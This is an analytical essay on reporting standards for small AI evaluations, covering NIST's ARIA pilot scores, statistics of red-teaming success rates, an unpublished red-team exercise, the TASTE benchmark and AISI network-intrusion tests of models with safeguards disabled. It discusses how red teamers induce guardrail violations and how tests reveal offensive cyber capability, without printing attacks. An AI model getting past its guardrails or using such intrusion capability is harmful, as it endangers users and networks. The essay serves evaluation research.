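Application C's overall score of 6.30 is the average of five question scores from model testing (9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95). Its results with real people did not affect that score. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high values came from small samples.

Taking the maximum keeps a good result in one test from hiding a bad one in another, but it also overstates risk when the scores are noisy. If an application is equally risky in all three tests and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will on average be 0.85 points too high. This bias shrinks with more data, so an application that NIST tested less would tend to look more dangerous than an equally risky one it tested more.

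The median causes the opposite problem. In the field tests of application B, testers' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers gave a score of 0.0, while annotators who read the field-test dialogues scored guardrail violations at 3.26. Testers may have missed spoilers that the annotators noticed. But nearly half the testers could also have reported spoilers, which would still leave the median at zero.

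The question about superfluous information seems not to have worked at all. The three applications all scored 4.69 in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field use. Three different applications are unlikely to get such nearly identical scores. Annotators made only 65 annotations in the whole category that contains this question, and the way NIST converted the answers to a ten-point scale may have contributed to the similarity. Pilots are useful for finding questions like this, and NIST should repair or drop this one before the next round.

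NIST warns that comparisons between the three columns are not meaningful, because each combines a different application with a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. These cautions are similar to the limits on inference in clinical pilots. Greenberg and colleagues still describe the risk as low for application A and moderate for the other two. Without uncertainty intervals, those labels have little more support than a ranking of the applications, which they declined to give.

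### The pilot extension's items applied to ARIA

| Item | Status | What NIST provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2b, objectives | Partly supplied | A general aim of trying out the methods, and questions about the applications |
| 7a, rationale for numbers | Missing from the plan | A statement that the pilot would be much smaller than the full evaluation |
| 6c, progression criteria | Missing from the plan | A date for the full evaluation |
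| 3b and 6b, changes after the start | Partly supplied | An acknowledgement that NIST linked questions to constructs after testing |
| 17a, uncertainty of estimates | Missing from the scores | A promise to develop methods for it |
| 22a, implications for the next round | Supplied | A list of planned improvements |
| 24, access to the protocol | Supplied | Public, dated versions of the plan |

In the August plan, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that the pilot would "exercise the ARIA evaluation environment". Their specific questions were about the applications, such as whether a red teamer could induce a violation and whether ordinary users would notice one. A clinical reader would also expect questions about the study itself, such as whether NIST could recruit enough testers and whether annotators could judge what they read.

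The plan gives no reason for the pilot's size. Nineteen field testers are enough to find confusing instructions, but a rate near 50% among 19 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online red teaming, but the example scores draw on the impressions of 51. These figures also need a fuller account, because they do not show how many of the others never started, dropped out or tested something else. Item 13a is meant to reveal such losses.

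NIST scheduled the full evaluation for spring 2025 before the pilot had begun. It tentatively set a workshop for February to discuss the pilot's results and plan the larger study, but the plan describes no result that would have delayed or stopped that study. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) states that NIST does not set measurement thresholds for outside organisations. This is sensible when a standards agency tests other people's products, but NIST could still have set thresholds for its own study. The pilot report appeared in November 2025, after the date planned for the full evaluation.

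Some changes came before testing. In June, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, asked how many violations red teamers could produce and listed the percentage of successful attacks among the metrics. In August they asked only whether an application could be induced to violate its guardrails, and they replaced the percentage with the number of sessions that included a successful attack. The change was probably an improvement, but the revision history describes the August edits only as clarifications and added detail, so readers must compare the two versions to find it.

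NIST made other changes after collecting the data. Researchers have to decide which questions measure which construct (the abstract quality they want to assess, such as validity or safety), and NIST did this only after testing. As late as December 2024, Schwartz and colleagues described a score with four dimensions of risk, but the published trees cover only one dimension, validity and reliability.

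The order matters because the score depends on which questions are used and how their scores are combined. For application B, NIST used five questions from the field testers' questionnaire. Helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction scored 5.00 each, accuracy 1.67 and spoilers 0.00, so the median was 5.00. An analyst who took validity to mean only accuracy and the absence of spoilers would have got 0.83, and one who averaged all five scores would have got 3.33. With everything else unchanged, either choice would lower the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55, and red teaming would determine that score instead of field use. Nothing suggests that NIST chose its questions to get a particular result. It discloses the order of events and intends to match questions to constructs while designing the next round.

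### The guardrail counts as feasibility findings

The central question for annotators was whether the application had violated a guardrail.

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | 185 | 49 |
| Not violated | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Question not reached | 223 | – |

These counts are weak evidence about the applications, because they combine results from all seven, from three scenarios, and from scripted, hostile and ordinary prompts. They are more useful as evidence about the method.

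Annotators did not reach the question in 223 of the 964 cases (23%), because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier one. In the 741 cases where they did reach it, they could not tell 111 times (15%). The share of violations among the 741 was therefore between 25%, if none of those 111 cases was a violation, and 40%, if all of them were. Sampling error would add only about three points either way if the annotations were independent, so more dialogues would not help much until annotators can decide more of the cases. Annotators need to know the series to judge whether a chatbot has revealed a spoiler, so better reference material might reduce the number of undecided cases. With a traffic-light rule, NIST could have stated in advance how many it would accept.

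The annotation workload is another feasibility result. Annotators made about 1.9 risk annotations per dialogue. NIST expects a fully operational ARIA to have thousands of field testers. If 3,000 people each tried three scenarios, annotators would have to make about 17,000 risk annotations at the same rate, nearly 18 times as many as in the pilot. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues call the process entirely manual and labour-intensive, and hope to automate part of it later.

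Calibration is the step in which annotators discuss difficult cases and, according to the design document, try to reach consensus in a formal review. If they cannot, NIST records their different answers separately instead of taking a majority vote. This preserves real disagreement, but the hardest cases may then have no single answer to count.

Among the yes-or-no answers, violations fell from 29% before calibration to 18% after it. The two columns may cover different dialogues, so the drop doesn't establish that annotators had been too strict and that discussion corrected them. The second column contains 267 decisions, and if each stands for one dialogue, they cover only about half of the 508 dialogues. The missing half could include the disputed cases, or cases that never went to review.

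The figures may also count different units, some dialogues and others annotations. Suppose 20 of 100 dialogues contain a violation, and annotators read those three times each and the others twice. Then 60 of 220 annotations, or 27%, will record a violation, compared with 20% of dialogues, even though no annotator has changed an answer. To show the effect of calibration, NIST would need to publish the answers for the same dialogues before and after it.

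NIST also tried to limit what testers and annotators knew. The interface hid the application's identity, and annotators were not told whether a dialogue came from a script, an attack or ordinary use, though Schwartz and colleagues admit that attacks are often easy to recognise. The application's identity may also have been poorly hidden from testers, since a participant's web page, *Red Teaming*, includes the remark that it was "very easy" to make a model reveal its "secret identity". If that meant the model's real name, testers' opinions of its maker could have influenced their questionnaire answers.

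### Why a red team's success rate is not a failure rate

ARIA's red teamers tried to produce as many violations as they could. The share of their attacks that succeeded therefore measures how well they did against the application in the time they had, and is a poor estimate of how often the application would fail in ordinary use.

Even as a measure of attacks, the rate depends on when testers stop. Suppose every attack has a 10% chance of success, and each tester stops after the first success or after ten attempts. About 10% of all attacks will succeed, about 65% of testers will succeed at least once, and the average of the testers' individual success rates will be about 24%. An author could honestly call any of these figures the success rate. The rate can be much higher if testers continue after a success. Someone who finds a working trick on the fifth attempt and then repeats it successfully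 fifteen times has succeeded in 16 of 20 attacks.

Skill matters just as much. Suppose one expert succeeds 60% of the time and nine novices succeed 2% of the time. If each makes 20 attempts, the overall success rate will be about 8%. If the expert makes 100 attempts and the novices make ten each, it will be about 33%, even though the application is the same.

Testers also learn from the replies they get, dropping approaches that fail and developing those that seem promising, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Time limits can narrow the range of attacks they try. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found that some testers with little time kept attacking the same area because it was easy to get harmful output there. A high success rate can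 therefore come from one well-known weakness, even if nobody has tested the harder areas.

ARIA's scores show that no fixed adjustment converts a red-teaming rate into a field rate. On the guardrail question, application A scored 3.87 in red teaming and 3.42 in field use, a small difference, while application B scored 5.40 and 3.26. Application C scored 4.24 in red teaming and 2.50 in field use, but 5.33 on the scripted prompts, which were mostly plain requests. The exact gaps are uncertain because the scores rest on small numbers, but they don't support the assumption that attacks are always the hardest test.

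NIST collected much of what readers need to interpret a red-teaming rate. Its questionnaire asked each red teamer how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort this took, and whether they had changed their strategy. The answers are self-reported, and testers can miss a violation or count one that an annotator would reject. Still, a table with one row per tester, showing attempts, confirmed successes, distinct strategies and time spent, would be much more useful than a single percentage. The pilot extension's participant count does not cover these details, because patients in a trial do not decide how many times to be treated or change the treatment as they learn.

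Published red-teaming reports often contain less. Feffer and colleagues found that only three of the six exercises had led to public examples of harmful output, and only one to a full set of the attacks, which numbered 38,961. Organisers usually disclosed the cost when they hired crowdworkers, but not when they used experts. Some findings were too sensitive to publish. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting such exercises and proposed questions for organisers to answer, including who the testers were, how long they had, what would count as success and whether others could reproduce the exercise.

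### What thirty attempts without a failure can show

A pilot in which nothing goes wrong is also easy to misread. Suppose an application fails with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

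For 30 attempts this gives 9.5%, so the data are compatible with failures as often as about one conversation in ten. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 10%. The coronary stent that succeeded in all 30 patients had a limit of about 11%, mainly because that interval was two-sided. To lower the limit to 1%, a team would need 299 attempts without a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an application that has 100,000 conversations a day will fail about 100 times a day.

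The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that they are a fair sample of the situations the team wants to draw conclusions about. Field tests may come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions if each attempt is a different person's conversation, but red teaming does not. If five testers each try six versions of one idea, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has five independent attempts instead of 30, and the upper limit is 45%.

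Adaptation is a more serious problem, because no adjustment to *n* can correct for it. A tester may need 30 failed attacks to learn how to make the thirty-first succeed, and that attack may then work every time for anyone who copies it. The success rate would go from zero to nearly 100% without any change to the application, and an upper limit of 9.5% would not describe the rate before or after the discovery. When a red team finds nothing, its report can support only the claim that these people, with these methods and this much time, did not find a violation.

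A clean red-teaming result also doesn't guarantee that an application will fail no more often in ordinary use than under attack. Application C did worse on scripted requests for hamburgers than it did under attack. Testers who concentrate on clever tricks may never make the plain request that causes a failure.

### Whether to act on a single serious failure

The argument for acting at once is that one confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen, whatever the sample size. If a meal planner gives a recipe with nuts to someone who has declared a nut allergy, its developer should fix the problem without waiting for a precise estimate of how often it happens, since the application may already be in use. The pilot extension for clinical trials also keeps the duty to report important harms in a study of any size. AI testers can repeat a test more easily than doctors can, because they can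 reset the application and enter the same prompt twenty times within minutes, while a doctor cannot give the same patient a treatment for the first time again.

There are serious objections, starting with the possibility that the failure is not real. If annotators wrongly flag 2% of harmless dialogues, they will raise about ten false alarms in 508 of them. A hasty correction may block one prompt and leave the cause in place. It also changes the application mid-study, and the ARIA plan required each application to return to the same starting state throughout testing. Publishing the exact prompt may help people who want to misuse it. A skilled and patient red team can find some failure in almost any application, so a rule that every failure halts the project would halt nearly all projects and reward developers who hire weak red teams.

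These objections are good reasons to confirm a failure first and to be careful about publishing the details, but not to keep the failure from the developer until the study ends. The developer can protect users of the public version while the testers continue with an unchanged copy. The organisers can also decide beforehand which failures are serious enough to report to the developer early, so that a dangerous recipe would qualify but a television spoiler would not.

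The report should then describe the failure, its likely consequences, how much effort it took to produce and how often it recurred when the testers repeated the prompt. It should not turn the failure into a rate for ordinary use. One failure in 508 independent conversations is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, so readers would learn very little from a reported rate of 0.2%.

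### The exercise without a published report

Some of ARIA's red teamers took part in a second exercise, whose report never appeared. Kennedy and colleagues describe how it was set up, and several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that organised it. The organisers chose the team from the 30 highest scorers in the online red teaming. The event took place on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, with a US government partner that Kennedy and colleagues call "undisclosed".

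Two teams attacked office software and other products submitted by four companies or other model owners, looking for six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's catalogue of generative AI risks was useful for red teaming. Choosing the best scorers makes sense for finding weaknesses, but their success rate would be an even worse guide to ordinary use than the full group's. Kennedy and colleagues' paper gives no results from the event.

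WIRED reported that the organisers had completed a report that remained unpublished. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee added that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the explanation rests on unnamed sources. It also cannot apply to all of NIST's work in this field, since the agency published the ARIA 0.1 report in November 2025, under the same administration.

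The decision withheld both the weaknesses in the four companies' products and the teams' opinion of NIST's risk catalogue. Some secrecy about the weaknesses may have been justified, at least until the companies had fixed them. There was no such reason to withhold the teams' opinion, which was a feasibility finding and the more useful result for anyone planning another exercise.

Items 23 and 24 of the pilot extension cover this situation. Item 23 asks for the study's registration number and the name of the registry, and item 24 asks where readers can find the protocol. In medicine, researchers are expected to register a trial before they enrol anyone. The entry records who is responsible, what they will measure and when they expect to finish. If the organisers of the CAMLIS exercise had registered it, the entry would have named the government partner, and outsiders could have seen that the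 completion date had passed without results. They could also have checked whether a later report covered both original objectives.

With registration, journalists could have learned that a report was due without relying on insiders, and officials would have had to explain why it was missing. Registration would not have forced anyone to publish, since registered clinical trials also go unreported and an agency under political pressure can leave an entry without results. Organisers could keep the attacks confidential and still register the number of testers, the types of product and the planned measures.

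ARIA 0.1 had something close to this without a formal registry. NIST published its plan before testing, kept a record of the revisions, and later published the report it had promised in the June draft. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues said that NIST also planned to release anonymised dialogues after each series of evaluations, but the public list of resources in NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* does not yet include any. With those dialogues, outsiders could repeat the annotation, investigate the discrepancy between the two sets of guardrail counts, and test how much the score depends on the choice of questions.

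## The TASTE benchmark: comparing models without randomisation

Many comparisons of AI models involve no human participants. Researchers give every model the same questions, count the right answers and publish the scores, much as NIST did with the fixed scripts in ARIA. The pilot extension does not formally cover such studies, but TASTE is still a useful test of its checklist. TASTE is a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) from August 2026. It does not call itself a pilot, but it is small and presents its methods as lessons for later data collection.

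### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell strong proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. This task has no answer key, so the benchmark used the judgement of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Working alone, they agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. After discussion, a researcher who reported strong confidence agreed with people outside that discussion 68% of the time.

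Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs.

Each model estimated the probability that the researcher preferred the first proposal four times per pair, with the proposals in both orders and the research questions shown or hidden. The average counted as one verdict. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher on 60% of pairs. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would match the researcher 77% of the time.

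### How much a score of 60% shows

If each pair counts as one independent trial, a score of 60% on 92 pairs has a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as "narrowly above chance". Their breakdown of its results adds up to 55.5 correct verdicts, or 60.3%, because a probability of exactly 50% earned half a point. Guessing would score 60.2% or lower 97.5% of the time, so Fable 5 would have been within the range of guessing without that half point.

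It was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score 59.6% on average and the worst 40.4%, which is almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues found. The standard deviation of the 19 scores is 5.1 points, and guessing would give 5.2. The match is partly a coincidence, since real models share some of their mistakes, but the overall scores provide hardly any evidence that the models differ.

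The pairs are not independent either. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, making up 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. If results within each group of ten had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error would grow from 10 points to about 15. One researcher labelled 38 pairs and another labelled 27, so the score depends heavily on the taste of two people.

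Some of the more detailed results are better evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues increased the reasoning effort, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% with the questions shown. That is the highest of 76 figures in the same breakdown, so it would be strong evidence only if the team had planned the comparison in advance.

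The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if the pairs are independent. On the 52 pairs without the four frequent proposals, the gap shrinks to about eight points (62% against 70%). The expert figure of 77% also depends on the method. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of the 92 pairs for which a researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. To calculate the 77%, Baig and colleagues mostly had to combine scores from different people.

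On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. A member of the team accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. The objection matters because, before discussion, researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap agreed with others on only 59% of pairs from different questions. That is close to Fable 5's score, although it was not measured on the same 92 pairs.

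In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran TASTE on newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 independent pairs, a below-chance score is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model gets 36 or fewer right (39%). A model can truly be worse than chance if it has a consistent preference that the researchers do not share. In the August results, four models matched the researcher on only 22% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, when that question was visible. They tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. A low score may therefore reflect a particular bias more than poor judgement in general.

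### The clinical advice for studies without randomisation

For medical pilots that do not randomise, Lancaster and Thabane (2019), in *Guidelines for reporting non-randomised pilot and feasibility studies*, recommend keeping the pilot extension as the main guide and leaving out or adapting whatever does not apply. Both helped to write the extension, and they edit the journal *Pilot and Feasibility Studies*. They based their advice on four years of reading submissions, without a survey of experts like the one used to develop the extension.

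Items 8a to 10 cover how a team generated its random sequence, how it concealed the sequence and who assigned participants to groups. According to Lancaster and Thabane, a study that measures one group before and after a treatment can ignore these items. A study with two groups formed without randomisation can adapt them and explain how people ended up in each group. One of their examples compared participants in a Royal Navy weight-loss programme with people on a waiting list.

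For pilots of observational studies, in which researchers assign no treatment, they recommend adding STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology). The checklist covers possible sources of bias and any other differences that could explain an association. Authors should also explain why their study is a feasibility study and, if they test hypotheses, report a formal sample size calculation.

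Much of this works for TASTE. Baig and colleagues state their objectives, define their outcome and list the limitations of their sample. They do not justify the number of pairs in advance, since 92 is the number that remained after filtering. The condition about hypothesis tests applies, because a claim that a model beats chance rests on a hypothesis test. With 92 independent pairs, a model whose true accuracy is 60% would pass such a test only about half the time. A study would need 194 pairs for 80% power, and more if many pairs shared proposals.

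But Lancaster and Thabane wrote for studies of people. An author could follow their advice closely and still publish an unfair comparison of two models, because neither checklist was designed around the ways such a comparison can go wrong.

### What makes a comparison of models fair

METR randomised tasks because a developer cannot fix the same bug twice, once with AI and once without. A model can answer the same question repeatedly, with no memory of earlier attempts unless the researchers provide it. When every model answers every item, differences in item difficulty largely cancel out, as they do in a rating study. Randomly assigning half the items to each of two models would only add noise.

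Fairness depends instead on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that researchers use to bring out what a model can do. Baig and colleagues tried several prompts on the same 92 pairs, and which model performed best depended on the prompt.

| What the model received | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor examples | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| The researchers' rubric (main result) | 60% | 59% | 51% |
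| Examples of earlier judgements | 54% | 65% | 35% |
| Rubric and examples | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Rubric, with a request for the model's own view | 60% | 60% | 62% |

In the main test, models predicted what a particular researcher preferred. For the last row, they gave their own opinion instead. Opus 5 went from 51% to 62% with this change and overtook Fable 5. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one row would wrongly think the ranking was settled.

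The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, and the test cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. That 37-point difference is larger than any plausible sampling error in a pilot.

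"Equal" elicitation is hard to define. A team can give every model the same prompt, but that prompt may favour the model it was developed on. The team can instead look for the best prompt for each model, but then the scores partly reflect how much effort the team put in. The first method shows what a user will get from a standard setup, while the second comes closer to showing what a model can do, which matters more when assessing whether it is dangerous. A pilot should state which method it used and report how much the scores change with the setup.

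*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) controls elicitation by design. It covers eight AI research problems. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but a second AI system, the same for every model, writes the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on a high-end chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing (interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. This does not contradict TASTE, because running experiments on a given problem and choosing between proposals are different skills. But someone who called both skills "research taste" could report that models are ahead of experts or behind them, depending on the benchmark.

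Model versions and settings have to stay fixed too, and reporting checklists for AI studies already cover this. TASTE used the highest effort setting that each model completed, but the settings differed between companies, and some models had no such setting.

The items must also be new to the models, since a model trained on them may reproduce the answers. Baig and colleagues share TASTE only with AI safety researchers who ask for it, and Sherburn does not release the TasteVal tasks at all. Restricting access protects later tests but makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items.

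Researchers can test a model's memory directly when the items come from published papers. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving the model a paper's title and authors and asking for as many details as it can recall. Running the same test on a model trained before the paper appeared shows how much a model can guess from the title and authors alone.

Finally, the grader must not favour one of the models. In TASTE the grader was a set of human labels. Other researchers had a majority view on 79 pairs, and it contradicted the label on 16 of them. The selection of proposals is a less obvious problem, because Opus 4.6 wrote them and picked the best of every four drafts before any human saw them. This removed most of the weak proposals that Opus 4.6 could recognise, so the test was probably harder for that model, which scored 45%, and for others with similar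 taste.

Items 8a to 10 still have some use, because evaluators often randomise something other than the models, such as the order of two answers, the selection of items from a larger pool or the choice of which rater sees which answer. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities changed by an average of 25 percentage points and Fable 5's by 4. Part of that change was ordinary variation between runs, but an author who skipped all the randomisation items would have no place to report the effect of order.

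### Items in place of patients

Much of the pilot extension covers recruitment, consent and dropout, which models don't go through. Applying these checklist items to the test items is more useful than marking them "not applicable". The participant diagram then shows how many test items remained after each step. In TASTE, 93 proposals by human researchers inspired 67 questions, of which 45 were kept. The scaffold drafted 80 proposals for each question and kept three, which gave the 135 that researchers scored. These produced 166 clear preferences and then 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues report nearly all of these steps. Without them, a reader would not know that the benchmark leaves out close calls.

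Models also have a form of dropout, because they sometimes refuse to answer. Fable 5 refused some of the TASTE questions. The team filled each gap with its answer to the same pair in reverse order or, failing that, its answer at lower effort. If neither existed, they used Opus 4.8's answer. These substitutions affected only 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt version, but Fable 5 scored just a fraction of a pair above the range expected from guessing, so the treatment of refusals could have decided whether it beat chance. A clinical reader would expect a report of missing data and a second analysis without the substitutes, and both make sense here.

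A harder problem is that benchmark items are seldom sampled from a defined population. A confidence interval describes what would happen if the researchers drew new items the same way, but many teams write their questions by hand or keep the ones that look interesting. The TASTE interval applies to pairs of proposals that one model wrote on topics from one fellowship programme, and between which a confident researcher saw a large difference, so it does not cover the everyday choice between two decent proposals.

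Clinical trials rarely draw a random sample of patients either. They take people who come to certain hospitals and agree to join. Randomisation still makes the comparison valid for those patients, and doctors then judge whether it applies to others. A comparison of models on fixed items is likewise valid for those items. Generalising is riskier with models, however, because their abilities can be very uneven. One model may do better on every chemistry question and worse on every law question, so the winner depends on the mix. Authors can at least state where the benchmark items came from, which ones they excluded and what mix they intended, just as trial authors report the equivalent for patients under CONSORT items 4a and 4c.

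A small set of items can arguably be enough, but choosing the best ones with item response theory requires results from many models on the full set, which a team piloting a new benchmark does not have. This method from educational testing uses the answers of many test-takers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites work that reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number. Even 3% would be about 860 items, or some 140 per benchmark.

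The scarcity of patients partly excuses the low power of clinical pilots. Model evaluators can often rerun a test overnight, but repeated runs reduce only the randomness in a model's answers, not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Suppose two models differ by 12 points on 50 prompts, with a standard error of 6.1 points, and half of the variance comes from randomness between runs. Running each prompt ten times would reduce the standard error to 4.5 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.3. Running 100 prompts once each would also reduce it to 4.3.

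Running a model can also be expensive. Scientific American describes a system that lets a ChatGPT model consult models from other companies when it gets stuck. It solved six or seven of ten mathematics problems, the best result in the test, but in some cases the AI systems ran up charges of almost $1,000 before giving a wrong answer. The expensive part of TASTE was the labels. Four researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every five questions, or about 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs. A benchmark that needs human labels can have a good reason to be small. When a program can check the answers and the team can generate more questions at little cost, an underpowered comparison is much harder to excuse than an underpowered clinical trial.

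### One success and a success rate

A pilot can support a firm conclusion that a model can do something at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models with their cyber safeguards switched off could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped its twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

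The first verified break-in was enough to prove that such a model could break into a network under those conditions, and a power calculation or comparison group would not have strengthened the proof. The pilot extension's limit on inference does not apply to this kind of claim. A single patient's recovery cannot prove that a drug works, because the patient might have recovered without it, whereas a break-in cannot happen without an attacker.

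The proof depends on someone checking that the model did not find the answer in a leaked file or receive help from the test environment. It also depends on the exact conditions. According to the institute's blog post on the test, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. The claim has to include those conditions, along with the disabled safeguards.

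Estimating the success *rate* requires ordinary statistics. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 100%, which applies only to repeated attempts on the same network. A run of failures is even weaker evidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts and a true success rate of 20%, it would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 12. Better elicitation might also have turned some failures into successes, just as a red team that finds nothing may only have lacked time or skill.

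### Two models on fifty prompts

Suppose a team gives two models the same 50 prompts to see how often each breaks a safety rule. Model A fails 12 prompts and model B fails six. Each count includes four prompts that both models fail.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 36 | 2 |
| A fails | 8 | 4 |

The failure rates are 24% and 12%, so the difference is 12 percentage points. An analyst who forgot that both models had the same prompts would calculate its standard error as if there were two separate samples:

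√(0.24 × 0.76/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50) = 0.076

The 40 prompts on which the models did equally well or equally badly add nothing to the difference. A paired comparison uses the other ten. If only A fails on *b* prompts and only B fails on *c*, the difference across *n* prompts is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(10 − 36/50) / 50 = 0.061

With separate samples, the team would have needed about 78 prompts per model for the same precision. The paired interval, 0.1 to 23.9 points, just excludes zero, so the team might be tempted to announce that B is safer.

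McNemar's test gives a different result. If the models were equally prone to failure, then on each of the ten prompts where only one model failed, that model would be as likely to be A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or 0.11, which is too high to rule out chance.

The two methods disagree because the interval relies on an approximation that works poorly with only ten informative prompts. The exact test is somewhat cautious with so few, and a common correction that counts only half the probability of the observed result gives a p-value of 0.065. Neither figure supports a confident claim. The result is also fragile. If B had passed one of the two prompts that it alone failed, the split would have been 8 to 1 and the exact test would have given 0.04. A team should name its method in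 advance, because choosing between the two after seeing both results would mislead readers.

A pilot report on this comparison should print the four counts so that anyone can redo the calculation. It can state that A failed 12 of these 50 prompts and B failed six. If the team has confirmed the failures, it can also state that both models can break the rule. It should not conclude that B is safer, or that the two are equally safe because the test was not significant. A failed eight of the ten prompts on which the models differed, and the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 44% to 97%, which is compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

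The most useful number for planning is the share of prompts on which the models differ, here 20%. If the team decides that a difference of *δ* would matter and expects the models to differ on a share *d* of prompts, the main study needs about

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

prompts for 80% power. With *d* = 0.20 and *δ* = 0.05, that is about 625. The pilot's estimate of *d* has an interval from 11% to 33%, which corresponds to anything between about 350 and 1,030 prompts, so a careful team would plan for more than 625. As in a rating study, *δ* should not be the difference observed in the pilot, here 12 points.

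Comparisons of an old model with a new one on TASTE need the same treatment. If Fable 5 got 55 pairs right and a newer model 46, the scores would be 60% and 50%. If the two models disagreed on 39 pairs, the margin of error for that ten-point difference would be about 13 points, so the apparent decline could be due to chance. Readers need each model's verdict on every pair, not just the overall percentages, to tell whether newer models are worse at judging proposals.

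### Reused items and replaced models

Evaluators commonly use a pilot to improve their prompts, which makes the pilot items easier for the model. Suppose a team tries four equally good prompts on 50 items that the model answers correctly 80% of the time. By chance alone, the best-scoring prompt will appear up to about six points better than it is. If those 50 items then make up a quarter of the main study, the bias in the final score is at most about 1.5 points. That seems tolerable, but not if the team tunes its prompts for only one of the two models or spends weeks rewriting them after reading individual failures.

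It is safest to keep pilot items out of the main study, as researchers do with external pilot data. But discarding items wastes a lot of work when each expert label takes an hour. A team that fixes its prompts, grader and software before the pilot and doesn't change them afterwards can reasonably keep the items and treat the pilot as internal. Otherwise, it can split the items at random beforehand and tune on only one part. Baig and colleagues used the same 92 pairs to compare prompts and to report their main results. They chose the prompt with the rubric and no examples for all models, after reading justifications in which models relied on crude clues about what each researcher liked. Those justifications are a better reason for the choice than the highest score would be, though only new pairs could show whether the choice affected the ranking.

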